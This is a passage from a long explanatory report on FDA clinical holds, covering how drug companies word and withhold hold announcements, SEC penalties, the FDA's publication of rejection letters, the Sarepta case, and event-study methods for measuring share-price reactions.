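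There is a dispute over what Rocket should have disclosed earlier. In their original claim, as summarised in Kessler Topaz's *Rocket Pharmaceuticals, Inc. (NASDAQ*, investors allege that the company added a new immune drug to the patients' pretreatment without telling the market, and that a patient became seriously ill and died after the change. Their main complaint is about what Rocket left out before the hold, rather than a long delay in announcing it.

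One of the first complaints, published by the Rosen Law Firm (2025), quoted a market commentary that called the news a "major, perhaps insurmountable, setback". The FDA lifted the hold within about three months, according to BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'Rocket Pharmaceuticals Inc.'*, and Rocket has since resumed dosing. This does not defeat the lawsuit, because the investors claim they overpaid for their shares before the news came out.

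Rocket Pharmaceuticals has promised to defend the case vigorously. In January 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, and the two sides finished their written arguments on 15 May. Its report for the quarter to 30 June recorded no ruling. About two-thirds of the 2025 rulings on motions to dismiss in life-science cases favoured the defendants, according to Goodwin's *Securities Litigation Against Life Sciences 2025 YIR*.

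In autumn 2026 the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey revived a case against another drug company, Ocugen. Law360's *3rd Circ. Topples Materiality Rule For Securities Suits* reported that the court dropped its long-standing rule that a share price that did not move on corrective news was conclusive proof that the earlier misstatement was immaterial. The change matters more for companies whose shares barely moved when they disclosed a hold than for Rocket, which could hardly have used this defence after its shares fell 62.8%.

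### How the FDA can alert the SEC

FDA staff know what the agency told a company, so they can recognise a misleading announcement. In February 2004, weeks after Biopure's Christmas Eve release, the FDA and the SEC announced a standard procedure that lets FDA employees report statements they suspect have misled investors through a central channel. The FDA can then refer the statements to the SEC's enforcement staff. FDA rules also allow the agency to share confidential records with other federal agencies that agree to protect them. John Taylor, the FDA's associate commissioner for regulatory affairs, became the liaison, according to a summary alongside Pink Sheet's *Biopure Disclosure Policies To Be Reviewed Under Hemopure SEC Settlement* (2006).

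The SEC can then compare the FDA's letter with the press release, and Arnold & Porter advises drug companies to expect this. But the procedure depends on someone at the FDA noticing a statement, and reviewers' job is to assess drugs, not read investor news. If a company says nothing, the FDA has no statement to refer. The Kiromic order mentions the hotline complaints and the self-report but no FDA referral. The agencies' information-sharing agreement of August 2026 could help catch companies that stay silent.

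### Were the penalties large?

Compared with the money raised, the fines were tiny.

| | Kiromic | Biopure |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first hold to disclosure | 58 days | 259 days |
| Raised from investors meanwhile | $40 million | More than $35 million |
| Fine on the company | None | None announced |
| Fines on executives | $145,000 | $200,000 |
| Fines as a share of money raised | 0.4% | 0.6% |

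Neither settlement required the company to return the money. These figures leave out legal fees and any private settlements, and they compare money that went to the companies with fines on individuals. For Chiriva-Internati, losing the job and being unable to run another public company for three years may well have cost more than the $125,000.

There is a reasonable case for not fining the companies. A fine on Kiromic would have fallen partly on the investors it had misled, and leniency gives other boards a reason to report themselves. The SEC can be much harsher with drug companies. Arnold & Porter cites one that paid $40 million over claims that it misled investors about trial results, though that case did not concern a hold.

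Fines are a weak deterrent for a company about to run out of cash. Kiromic had about three and a half months' money left, and disclosing the holds could have stopped the offering it needed to survive. The prospect of a larger fine would have done little to change its decision not to disclose them. Personal penalties for executives, or underwriters who ask to see the FDA's latest correspondence, would be more likely to prevent such concealment.

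### Concealment that nobody found

Nobody outside the government can say how often companies hide holds, because there is no public list of holds and the known cases are only the ones that came out some other way. Kiromic and Biopure both sold shares and kept talking about the trials, which left documents for investigators. Enforcement figures don't give a rate either. Kiromic was the SEC's third case in six months over life-science companies' statements about trials and products, according to Fenwick's *Is the SEC Cracking Down on Life Science Companies Misleading Investors?* (2024), but that count is not limited to holds.

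A company that sold no shares, said little and got its hold lifted before the next quarterly report might never attract attention. Another could abandon the drug and cite business priorities. Some companies that didn't announce a hold would have acted lawfully, because the hold was immaterial or they had no duty to disclose it, so a full list of unannounced holds would overstate the wrongdoing. To measure misconduct, the FDA would have to match its hold orders with companies' filings and share sales, and someone would then have to judge each case.

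## How do companies word their announcements?

Kiromic's first press release about its holds left out the words "clinical hold". A company can also use the right words, write nothing false and still leave investors with little idea of how serious a hold is. The invented company Solo might announce its liver hold like this:

> Solo has finished making the drug supply for its next trial. The company also announced that the FDA has placed its current trial on clinical hold after a single report of liver injury, which is under review. No other participant has had a similar event. Solo is working closely with the FDA and expects to resume dosing by the end of the year.

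Those four sentences contain a piece of good news, the FDA's action, a cause, a reassurance and a forecast. Real announcements draw on the same parts.

### Reading the parts

Moderna disclosed in February 2025 that the FDA had put its norovirus vaccine trial on hold. The hold followed "a single adverse event report" of Guillain-Barré syndrome, according to *Analyst confident in Moderna's cancer vaccine but highlights other challenges*. The word "single" makes the cause sound small, but how much one case matters depends on how rare the illness is. Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and sometimes causes paralysis, affects roughly one or two people in 100,000 each year. In a trial that followed 20,000 people for six months, chance alone would produce only 0.1 to 0.2 cases, so one case is enough to concern a regulator.

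"Placed on clinical hold" is an exact description of the FDA's action. "Partial clinical hold" is also exact, but investors then need to know which part of the trial has stopped. Companies can describe the same order in softer phrases, such as "requested additional data" or "paused enrolment", without disclosing that they now need the FDA's permission to continue.

The forecast depends partly on the FDA. The agency has thirty days to reply once Solo has sent a complete answer, so a restart by 31 December assumes that the answer goes in by about 1 December and that the FDA accepts it the first time or replies early. The FDA may refuse, as it did twice in four months with Biopure. US law gives companies some protection when a forecast fails if they labelled it as a forecast and attached meaningful warnings. This is one reason drug companies' press releases end with long paragraphs of risks.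 The protection does not cover false statements about the present.

Some reassurances are more informative than others. "Working closely with the FDA" adds almost nothing, because a sponsor on hold has to deal with the FDA to resume its trial. Solo's statement that "no other participant has had a similar event" can be checked, and the company would be in trouble if it were false.

When a company announces good news alongside a clinical hold, readers usually can't tell whether it did so to soften the news of the hold or because it had both to report that day.

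### Four recent holds

| Company | Product | Where investors heard | What the hold covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | Norovirus vaccine | Annual results, 14 February 2025 | A phase 3 trial |
| Gilead | KITE-753, a cell therapy for lymphoma | Earnings call, 29 October 2026 | Part of two trials |
| Biohaven | Opakalim, an epilepsy drug | Regulatory filing, September 2026 | Recruitment to one of two late-stage trials |
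| Newron | Schizophrenia treatment | Update and investor call, October 2026 | US study centres in a phase 3 programme |

Moderna (2025) announced the hold with its 2024 results. Carey (2025), in *Guillain-Barré case puts Moderna norovirus vax trial on hold*, described the earnings report as positive overall, with $3.2 billion in revenue for the year. That is generous, since fourth-quarter sales beat analysts' forecasts but had fallen by about two-thirds from a year earlier. The hold was one item among many for a company of Moderna's size, but according to the summary in *Earnings call transcript*, analysts still asked about it on the call.

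Moderna also told investors that the trial was fully enrolled in the Northern Hemisphere and that the company was preparing to enrol for a second season in the Southern Hemisphere. Knowing that the northern trial was full is useful because a hold does less damage once the volunteers are in. Investors would still have to judge whether the hold would last long enough to interfere with the second season.

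Biohaven gave the clearest account of the four. Alvarado (2026) described its filing in *FDA places partial hold on Biohaven's epilepsy drug*. The FDA wanted more data on a metabolite (a substance that forms when the body breaks down a drug) found in rodent studies. Biohaven had to stop recruiting for its RISE-2 trial until it supplied the data, but patients already in the trial would continue treatment. A second trial, RISE-3, was fully enrolled and still due to produce results in 2026. Investors could therefore tell what had stopped, why, and what would continue. The account left out how worrying the metabolite was, which Biohaven may not have known.

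Biohaven disclosed the hold quietly, in a filing. Its *Press Releases* list has no entry for the hold between a licensing agreement for opakalim on 26 August and a cancer conference presentation on 28 September. A filing is a proper way to inform the market, and the news soon spread. The shares fell $2.21, or 14.73%, on 10 September, according to SueWallSt's *Biohaven Investigation Notice* (2026), an advertisement seeking investors who might sue. That took them from about $15.00 to $12.79.

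The licensing partner, SK Biopharmaceuticals of South Korea, went ahead with the deal anyway, and Biohaven (2026) announced on 3 December that it had closed. Partners often see correspondence that shareholders don't, so SK's decision is a mildly encouraging sign about the hold. The evidence is weaker because outsiders don't know whether SK renegotiated any of the terms.

A second announcement can give investors new information. In October, the Italian company Newron told investors that it had received the "anticipated" written communication from the FDA about a hold at its US study centres and was preparing a response (Newron, 2026). "Anticipated" is fair, since written reasons always follow a hold. "Preparing" is more important, because investors could tell from it that the FDA's thirty-day period for replying had not started.

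The words "at U.S. study centers" also limit the news to the United States. Readers have to find out for themselves whether hospitals in other countries can carry on, and whether the company could use their results without the American patients.

### Why a company might prefer a voluntary pause

KITE-753 is a CAR-T therapy, made by re-engineering a patient's immune cells to attack the cancer. Gibney (2026), in *Gilead reveals partial clinical hold on 2 CAR-T cell therapy trials*, reported that Gilead first paused the two trials voluntarily, and that they then went on partial hold while the company investigated safety. The article describes Gilead as placing the hold itself. Only the FDA can impose a clinical hold, so that wording probably confuses the company's pause with the agency's order.

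After a voluntary pause, unlike a clinical hold, the sponsor can legally restart the trial when it thinks the problem is solved. A sensible company would still talk to the FDA first, because the agency can impose a hold at any time.

A voluntary pause may also prevent a hold, because stopping the drug removes the most urgent reason for one. The company can act within hours, choose which patients the pause covers, and tell investors that it acted out of caution instead of having to explain an FDA order. But calling the pause voluntary does not make the reason for it any less material.

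A hold means that the FDA found one of the grounds listed in its regulation, such as an unreasonable risk to participants or too little information to judge the risks. It also means that the company no longer controls the timetable. A pause means that the company, which has the most information about the drug, thought stopping was better than continuing, even though stopping delays its work and costs it money. No one outside the company has to check that judgment, and no rule requires the company to publish a list of what must change. I would not treat either label as reliably better news.

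A company can truthfully call a pause "voluntary" and still mislead investors. For example, the FDA might tell Solo by phone that it will impose a hold on Friday unless the trial stops, and Solo might then stop it on Thursday. Solo did make the decision, but an investor who heard only about a voluntary pause would misunderstand the FDA's view, and a court might well call the announcement a half-truth.

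Xenon, which develops drugs for brain disorders, announced a pause in a depression trial in September 2026. Its main drug, azetukalner, acts on the same family of potassium channels as Biohaven's opakalim. *Xenon shares fall following depression trial pause* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the company "has paused enrollment" after neuropsychiatric side effects. This wording describes a pause by Xenon rather than an FDA hold, but leaves open whether the FDA had raised the side effects with the company beforehand.

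Xenon put the news in a press release whose title instead announced its application to sell azetukalner for focal seizures, a common form of epilepsy. Despite the good news in the title, the shares fell by as much as 30% that morning. That was about twice Biohaven's fall after an actual FDA hold, though the companies differ in many ways that affect a share price.

Accounts of the cause also differ. Gardner led with the side effects, while Quartr's *Xenon Pharmaceuticals (XENE) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026) lists a later investor event at which the psychiatry programme was paused for "dose optimization". Both can be right, because a company that sees side effects may well look for a better dose, but investors can learn why the dose needed changing only from the first account.

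Bristol Myers Squibb also paused trials of zola-cel, a CAR-T therapy for autoimmune disease, in August 2026. *Novartis, Bristol Myers pause autoimmune CAR-T trials due to safety concerns* (Wu, 2026) reported this together with Novartis's decision to halt development of a rival therapy for several diseases. The headline used "pause" for both, although the prospects for investors are quite different because a company that halts development may never return to the drug.

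### What companies leave out

The best evidence on omissions comes from rejections. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015) used FDA staff's access to the agency's confidential complete response letters to compare them with what the companies told the public. They covered all 61 applications that first received such a letter from the FDA's main drug centre between 11 August 2008 and 27 June 2013. They split each letter and press release into separate statements, sorted these into seven broad subjects and 64 narrower ones, and checked which of the FDA's statements matched one in the press release.

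A press release only had to cover the same issue as the FDA's letter to count as a match, according to *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015), a critique by two lawyers who write for the drug industry. Even by this loose test, companies left out most of what the FDA had told them.

| Subject of the FDA's statements | Statements in letters | Matched in press releases | Left out |
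|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the drug works | 191 | 30 | 84% |
| Safety | 150 | 22 | 85% |
| Everything else | 346 | 41 | 88% |
| All | 687 | 93 | 86% |

Companies issued no press release for 11 of the 61 letters, and for another 13 they issued one that matched nothing in the letter. In these 24 cases (39%), the public therefore learned none of the FDA's reasons from a press release. Missing press releases only partly explain the low total, because the other companies disclosed only about 17% of the reasons they received, assuming the 11 letters without a release were of average length.

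Companies were more open about what they had to do next. The FDA asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness in 32 letters, and 19 of the press releases had a matching statement. In the other 13 cases, companies did not tell investors in a press release about the requested trial, which could take years.

The most serious omission concerned deaths. In seven letters, the FDA noted a higher death rate among patients who got the drug, but only one company mentioned this in its press release. Some of the differences may have been due to chance, though Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) pointed out that outsiders could not judge this because they could not identify the other six drugs.

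The Rheumatologist quoted Lurie, then an FDA associate commissioner, as saying that only a minority of the press releases made clear that the company could not start selling the drug.

Karst and Torrente objected that the study did not distinguish material reasons from the rest, or establish how many of the companies had to report to the SEC. A letter gives about 11 reasons on average, and some of them surely would not interest an investor. Karst and Torrente also noted that for 33 letters the company had mentioned the rejection in both a press release and an SEC filing, and that in seven of these cases the filing had more detail than the press release.

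I think the objection weakens the 86% figure but has little effect on the findings on deaths and new trials, because a small company could not easily call either of those details trivial.

A later FDA study, *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), covered 103 letters from 2008 to 2017 in which the FDA declined to begin a full review of an application, usually because something was missing. US-listed companies disclosed 14 of their 42 letters, a higher share than private companies, which disclosed one of 35. The one private company that disclosed its letter was preparing to list its shares. Across all 103 letters, companies disclosed 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons for refusal, or 5%.

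Larger companies disclosed a smaller share of their letters, as the materiality rule predicts. Companies with more than 1,250 employees disclosed 5 of 51, and smaller ones disclosed 11 of 51. Companies that did disclose acted fairly quickly, taking a median of five days.

### Why outsiders can't run the same test on holds

Neither study covers clinical holds, so their percentages should not be applied to holds. A complete response letter ends a full review and may contain dozens of objections, whereas a hold order may rest on one. A company announcing a hold could easily disclose a larger share of the objections.

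An outside researcher would need two things to find the real figure: the FDA's hold letters, which are confidential, and a list of all holds, which is not public. A sample of announced holds would leave out every company that did not disclose its hold. The researcher could use it to compare companies' wording with one another's but not with the FDA's.

FDA staff have the hold letters and could compare them with the companies' announcements. To protect the companies, they could publish totals without names, as both studies of rejected applications did. Holds would be harder to study because the FDA can impose one by telephone and may not send the written letter until weeks later. In those cases, it would be fair to compare a company's first announcement with what the FDA said on the call.

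### The sponsors' side

That delay is the best excuse for a first announcement with few details. If a company is unsure after the call whether the hold is full or partial, and guesses at the cause, it may have to correct itself after people have traded on the guess. Advaxis said its hold affected only one drug, but that was out of date within about a month.

A full account can also expose a patient, because in a small trial neighbours may recognise a participant who falls ill from their age, hospital and symptoms. Companies have commercial reasons to be brief too. Karst and Torrente argue that competitors would use published FDA letters to gain an advantage, and a hold letter may describe how a company makes its drug.

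These arguments justify leaving some things out, but not being vague about what the FDA has ordered. Once the FDA's letter arrives, a company can no longer use the telephone call as an excuse. Karst and Torrente strongly oppose releasing the letters, but they accept that the FDA's frustration at having to keep quiet while companies criticise its decisions may be "justified in some situations".

A company that knows little about a hold can still state precisely what it does and does not know. Solo could announce on the day after the call that the FDA had ordered it to stop giving the drug because of one liver injury, that it did not yet know what the agency would require, and that it expected written reasons by 1 October. This would give investors a date to follow up without guessing at the cause or the restart date.

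## What changes when the FDA publishes its decisions itself?

The FDA occasionally announces a hold itself. On Friday 18 July 2025, it said in a press release that it had stopped Sarepta Therapeutics' gene therapy trials for limb girdle muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. Three patients had died, apparently of acute liver failure, after receiving either Elevidys, the gene therapy Sarepta sells for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, or an experimental therapy that uses the same type of virus to carry genes into cells.

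### Sarepta and the public hold

The FDA gave its reason in the words of its own regulation, saying that trial participants faced "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". Investors in most companies never see the FDA's reason for a hold, but Sarepta's investors saw it on the first day. The agency also revoked a special status it had given Sarepta's gene-delivery technology. It asked the company to stop shipping Elevidys, which the hold on trials did not cover because it was an approved product, and told the public that Sarepta had refused.

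Sarepta's shares closed that Friday at $14.07, down 35.94%, and lost another 5.01% in after-hours trading, according to RTTNews' *FDA Suspends Sarepta's Gene Therapy Trials After Deaths*. Sarepta had confirmed the third death that day, but the FDA seems to have announced the hold after the market closed at 4 p.m., so the 35.94% fall would not reflect it. PPMD (2025), a patient group for Duchenne families, logged the announcement at 7:57 p.m. The after-hours fall is a better measure of the reaction to the hold, but it also reflects the dispute over Elevidys.

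Journalists revealed the third death on 17 July, and Sarepta told investors the next day, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Sarepta halts Elevidys shipments following FDA pressure*. According to PPMD, Sarepta said it had reported the case to the FDA on time, so the agency would have known about a death in a listed company's trial before the shareholders did.

The following Monday Sarepta relented and agreed to pause all US shipments from 22 July. BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys* reported that the company cited the need for a good working relationship with the regulator. Public pressure may have contributed, but a company with products under FDA review has strong reasons to please the agency anyway. By 30 July Sarepta had followed an FDA recommendation to resume shipping Elevidys for patients who can walk, but shipments for those who cannot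 stayed paused. AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025) reported that American and Brazilian authorities had concluded that the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil was unrelated to the drug.

The release cites no legal authority for announcing the hold. The FDA's confidentiality rule mainly protects the existence of an IND, which the release did not reveal because the trials were already public.

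In an earlier case, Merck disclosed in July 2017 that the FDA had put a hold on trials of its cancer drug Keytruda in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. At the end of August the FDA issued its own alert to doctors, because more patients had died in the groups given Keytruda than in the comparison groups. Keytruda was on sale for other cancers, so doctors could legally have prescribed it for myeloma.

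Both announcements concerned deaths, and in both cases doctors were already using the product, or a close relative of it, outside the trials. That gave the FDA a good public health reason to speak. The FDA is choosing which holds to publicise, so its silence about another hold does not mean that the problem is minor.

### The experiment with rejection letters

The FDA has gone much further in publishing complete response letters, the letters in which it rejects drugs. An FDA task force proposed publishing them in 2010, but industry objected and the agency did not act, according to *An Incomplete Response*, a Life Science Leader column by Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner. Scott Gottlieb, who later ran the FDA, favoured publication at his confirmation hearing but then decided against it. He later said the obstacle "was never industry objections; it was FDA resources", because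 staff would have had to black out the confidential parts of every letter.

Under Commissioner Marty Makary, the FDA went ahead with publishing its decisions. The first batch, in July 2025, covered only drugs that it had since approved, which were legally easier to disclose. The second included applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
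| July 2025 | The FDA releases more than 200 letters on drugs it later approved |
| 4 September 2025 | It releases 89 more, on unapproved products, and promises to publish future letters promptly |
| 20 April 2026 | An unnamed drug company petitions the FDA to change the process |
| Late April 2026 | Releases stop |
| Early July 2026 | The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent, confirms a pause |
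| 10 July 2026 | The FDA posts a new batch anyway |
| 2 October 2026 | Its transparency roadmap presents publication as continuing |
| 12 November 2026 | Releases appear to have paused again |

Even the size of the July batch is uncertain. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026) gives 14 in its title, while BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026) gives 16. One letter was dated 9 July, which showed that the agency could publish a rejection within a day or so of sending it. Four months later, Liu reported the apparent new pause.

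The programme has also lost its main champion, Makary, who has left the agency. *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter from the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, reported that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced in early December that Sara Brenner would return as acting commissioner when Kyle Diamantas left.

The legal basis for publishing the letters was weak from the start. FDA regulations bar the agency from acknowledging an unapproved application unless somebody has already made it public, as Florence and colleagues pointed out in August 2025. The FDA used to hold that publishing the letters would require a change in regulation, according to the consumer group CSPI (2026), but it began publishing them without one. In April 2026, the month the releases stopped, Makary asked Congress for explicit authority. Supporters could present the request as a way to strengthen existing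 powers, but a speaker named Conti suggested in RAPS's *Expert* that the agency worried it might lack the power.

### Would the proposed rule reach clinical holds?

The government's regulatory agenda, published in July 2026, lists a proposed rule that almost certainly would not cover clinical holds. The rule would "clarify and expand the discretion" of the FDA commissioner to release complete response letters and their predecessors, known as not approvable letters. Eglovitch quotes the FDA's plan to drop the presumption that "the mere existence of a marketing application", a request to sell a drug, is confidential commercial information. The agenda entry does not mention investigational new drug applications (INDs) or holds.

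The new rule could also loosen secrecy around holds if it is written broadly, because the regulation on INDs borrows part of its secrecy rule from the one on marketing applications. But the agenda describes a power over two kinds of letter, neither of which is a hold order. The same agenda includes a separate rule on INDs, meant to speed up applications for phase 1 trials. The FDA's description of that rule covers delay and regulatory burden but does not mention disclosure.

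The FDA planned to issue the proposal on letters in October 2026 but appears not to have done so by early December. Agencies often miss the dates on their agendas, sometimes by years. After issuing a proposal, the FDA would normally take public comments and then write a final rule, so the programme would continue on its current basis for some time even if the proposal came soon.

Two other changes relate more closely to holds. In its October roadmap, the agency encouraged sponsors to announce an IND when they file it, as Studna reported. This could matter legally because once a sponsor has acknowledged an IND, the FDA may acknowledge it too, and then has more room to confirm a hold, as it did with Sarepta.

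Under the information-sharing agreement that the FDA and the SEC signed on 31 August 2026, the FDA can privately share information about clinical holds with the SEC. The law firm Troutman (2026) lists clinical hold letters among the documents that could now come up in an SEC investigation or a review of a company's filings. The SEC needs written permission to share the FDA's information outside its own staff, according to WilmerHale's *SEC and FDA Sign Memorandum of Understanding to Share Non-Public Information* (2026). The agreement lasts three years, and either agency can end it on 30 days' notice.

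Outside the FDA, then, a government lawyer is the most likely reader of a hold letter sent to a company like the hypothetical Solo. That should discourage false statements, but it doesn't help a patient deciding whether to join the trial or a shareholder who wants to know this week what the FDA objected to.

### Arguments over publication

The FDA's first argument is that companies give misleading accounts of its decisions. In the FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), Lowell Zeta, the acting chief of staff, cited Lurie and colleagues' comparison of letters with press releases and warned that companies' omissions may mislead patients and investors. Publication lets anyone repeat that comparison for a single company. In *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), Debevoise warned clients that plaintiffs and the SEC may cite discrepancies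 between a company's statement and the letter.

Some companies have already changed what they disclose. In February 2026, Disc Medicine published the FDA's rejection letter for its rare-disease drug bitopertin when it announced the decision. Its chief executive, John Quisel, told investors that the company was "proud to be part of" a new standard, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. This is only one example, and companies with relatively mild letters have the most to gain from publishing them. Still, a company that expects the FDA to publish its letter has less reason to write a vague press release.

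Rachel Turow, who heads the FDA practice at the law firm Skadden, observed in BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA's Real-Time CRL Disclosures* that a complete response letter (CRL) contains more than securities regulation requires a company to disclose. A company can therefore comply fully and still leave investors with incomplete information.

The title of that article makes the bluntest criticism, that investors gain most. Makary left the policy open to it by naming "investors and shareholders" among the beneficiaries when the FDA announced prompt release, and it is fair to ask why a drug regulator should spend scarce staff time on them. But the criticism applies less to holds than to rejections. Zeta's list of people who need to see the FDA's reasoning starts with patients considering whether to enrol in a clinical trial. The main trials are usually over by the time the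 FDA rejects a drug, but it imposes a hold while patients are still deciding whether to enrol, or whether to stay in another trial of the same drug.

The unnamed company's petition, which the law firm Covington & Burling filed, mainly asks the FDA to notify a manufacturer before publishing its letter and allow ten days to contest the release, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA's trove of rejection letters*. The company also argues that letters about unapproved drugs can "mislead the public" and cause "unjustified concerns" about a product that the FDA later approves. The same objection applies to a company's own vague announcement, which can mislead people in the other direction.

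The complaint that the letters reveal secrets is stronger. A letter may describe a manufacturing fault in enough detail to help a competitor, and the petitioner pointed to confidential details that the FDA had failed to black out. Letters also exposed applications that had not been public, 36 of 127 (28%) according to Dickos and Butler (2026) in *CRL Release Update*, a post on a blog about FDA law. The FDA estimates that about 96% of novel drug and biologic filings are already known, which would imply a much lower share. The two figures may cover different kinds of application. Many rejected applications are for new versions of old drugs, such as Grace Therapeutics' injectable nimodipine in the July batch, and companies have less reason to publicise those.

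Ten days' notice would suit a rejection letter better than a hold. After a hold, the company would have undisclosed market-moving news while it argued over redactions, and patients would be signing consent forms for related trials without knowing about it. The FDA could avoid this by announcing the hold before it publishes the letter. A one-line notice giving the trial's registry number, the date and whether the hold is full or partial would contain no manufacturing secrets, so it would need none of the redaction work that deterred Gottlieb. The letter, which may not exist for another thirty days, could follow after the company had commented on it.

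Readers who saw only the word "hold" in such a notice might assume a death when the FDA had objected to paperwork on one batch, and the company would have to explain itself the same day. Adding a broad category of reason, such as safety, manufacturing or trial design, would remove much of that problem while revealing little confidential information.

### What rivals learn

The FDA's other main argument is that developers can read why the agency rejected a similar drug and avoid the same mistake. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, reported on a paper in the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences* that makes this case, and quoted one expert who called failures "first and foremost, sources of knowledge".

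The most relevant research concerns trial results rather than FDA letters. Hsu, Lee, Moon and Oh studied the period after a 2007 federal law expanded mandatory reporting of clinical trials, and found that companies became more likely to drop projects when they could see more of what had happened to their rivals' projects. That is evidence that competitors act on each other's disclosures. Abandoning a drug that shares a fatal flaw with a rival's saves money and spares trial volunteers, but a company might also read too much into one bad result and abandon a drug that would have worked.

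A hold gives competitors less reliable information about their own drugs than a finished trial does. The FDA imposes many holds over product quality, and a company learns nothing about its own drug from a contaminated batch at a competitor. In Sarepta's case, by contrast, any company using the same virus type, or a similar one at high doses, would want to know at once that the FDA suspected the virus of causing fatal liver failure. Rivals would therefore learn fairly little from a list of holds unless the FDA also published its reasons. But publishing the reasons poses the greatest risk to trade secrets.

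If a small company spends years finding out that a dose is toxic, publication could let a larger rival skip that stage at the small company's expense. In theory, this could discourage early experiments. The 2007 law is only a partial comparison, since dropping a project in response to a rival's result is different from never starting one because rivals will see the results.

### Would publicity make the FDA more willing to order a hold?

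Nobody seems to have measured the effects of the FDA publishing its own decisions. The Sarepta case shows that FDA leaders can see advantages in a public hold. Makary presented that hold as proof that "this FDA takes swift action when patient safety is at risk". Announcing holds lets the agency claim credit for them and makes it easier to blame for a death in a trial it allowed to continue. Both would push it to order more holds.

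Publishing holds could also make the FDA more reluctant to impose them. Officials would know that a public hold may wipe out much of a small company's value in an afternoon. Patients with no other treatment would know to complain to the agency, and everyone could see when a hold turned out to be unnecessary. The FDA's partial retreat on Elevidys is not a clear example, because it concerned shipments of an approved drug and the agency had learned by then that the Brazilian death was unrelated.

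A third possibility seems more likely than either of these, which is that both sides might work harder to settle before the FDA issued an order. FDA staff already try to resolve most problems with the sponsor first. If a formal hold led automatically to a public notice, a company would have a much stronger reason to accept changes on the call, or to pause the trial itself and describe the pause as voluntary. The number of holds could fall even if the FDA remained just as cautious. Patients might be just as safe, or safer if companies gave way sooner, but the public would see fewer of the agency's concerns.

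RAPS reported an expert's related concern that publishing rejection letters may hinder talks between the agency and sponsors. Reviewers may write more defensively if they know a letter will be public, and companies may put less in writing. The prediction is plausible, but no published data seem to support it so far.

The letter programme's stops and starts offer a possible test. Somebody with access to the files could compare the FDA's rejection rate, and the length and frankness of its letters, before September 2025, during the months of prompt release and during the pause. The July batch covered about eleven weeks and held 14 to 16 letters, so the first period of prompt release, a little over seven months, probably produced only 40 to 50. The FDA's leadership also changed along the way. The comparison might detect a large shift but would miss a modest one.

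## How is the stock market reaction measured, and how large is it?

A share can fall on the day of a clinical hold for unrelated reasons. The whole market may have dropped, or investors may have been selling drug company shares all week. Economists isolate the effect of one piece of news with an event study, which compares a share's return with the return it would probably have had without the news.

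In studies of stopped trials, share prices typically fell by around 15% for small drug companies and by close to nothing for large ones. Nobody seems to have published a full event study of clinical holds alone, so these figures come from small samples or from related kinds of news.

### Building an event study

Dolley carried out the first event study in 1933, according to the textbook chapter *Event Studies*. The first step in the method is to identify the event date, which is the first trading day on which investors could act on the news. For news published after the market closes, this is the next trading day. Allogene, a cell therapy company, disclosed a hold after the close on a Thursday, and GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported that its shares were down 43% by late the next morning. A study that used Thursday as the event date would have missed this drop.

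The choice of date can change the result even in a large sample. Singh, Rocafort and colleagues (2022), in *The reaction of sponsor stock prices to clinical trial outcomes*, tried four dates for each trial. For trials that missed their main goal, the average abnormal return was −1.97% on the day the sponsor first published any results, but only −0.20% on the day the last patient was examined.

The event date for a clinical hold has to be the day of disclosure, because investors cannot react to a telephone call they don't know about. Even that day can be unclear when the first announcement is as vague as Kiromic's.

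Next, the researcher estimates how the share usually moves from a period of ordinary trading before the event, called the estimation window. *How does news affect biopharma stock prices?* (Cho, Singh and Lo, 2024) used the period from 200 to 30 days before each event. The 30-day gap stops early leaks of the news from distorting the baseline.

The simplest common baseline is the market model:

expected return = alpha + beta × market return

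Alpha is the share's average daily return when the market does not move. Beta is how far the share usually moves for each 1% move in the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

Suppose the invented company Solo announces its liver hold before the market opens. Its alpha is 0 and its beta is 1.2.

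| | Market return | Expected return for Solo | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | −1% | 1.2 × −1% = −1.2% | −30% | −28.8% |
| Day 1 | +0.5% | 1.2 × 0.5% = +0.6% | −4% | −4.6% |
| Both days | | | | −33.4% |

On day 1 the abnormal fall is larger than the actual fall, because Solo's shares should have risen with the market. Adding daily percentages is conventional but slightly inaccurate for large falls. Someone who held Solo throughout lost 32.8%, because the 4% fall applied to an already lower price.

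### Is the fall more than noise?

Small drug companies' share prices fluctuate a lot even without news. If Solo's abnormal returns on ordinary days have a standard deviation of 5%, its fall on day 0 is nearly six standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance. Researchers commonly require about two standard deviations for statistical significance, or about 10% in this example, so a 9% fall at Solo would not qualify.

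Legion has fifty drugs, so a much smaller fall in its share price would be statistically significant. If the standard deviation of its returns is 1.5%, any fall of more than about 3% would qualify. But the expected loss from the liver hold is only 0.13% of Legion's value, which is too small for an event study to detect in a single company.

Averaging over many events removes much of the noise. If 100 unrelated events each have a standard deviation of 5%, their average has a standard deviation of 0.5%. This calculation assumes that share prices are no more volatile on the event day than in the estimation window. That is plainly false on the day of a hold, so the calculation can make a weak result look significant.

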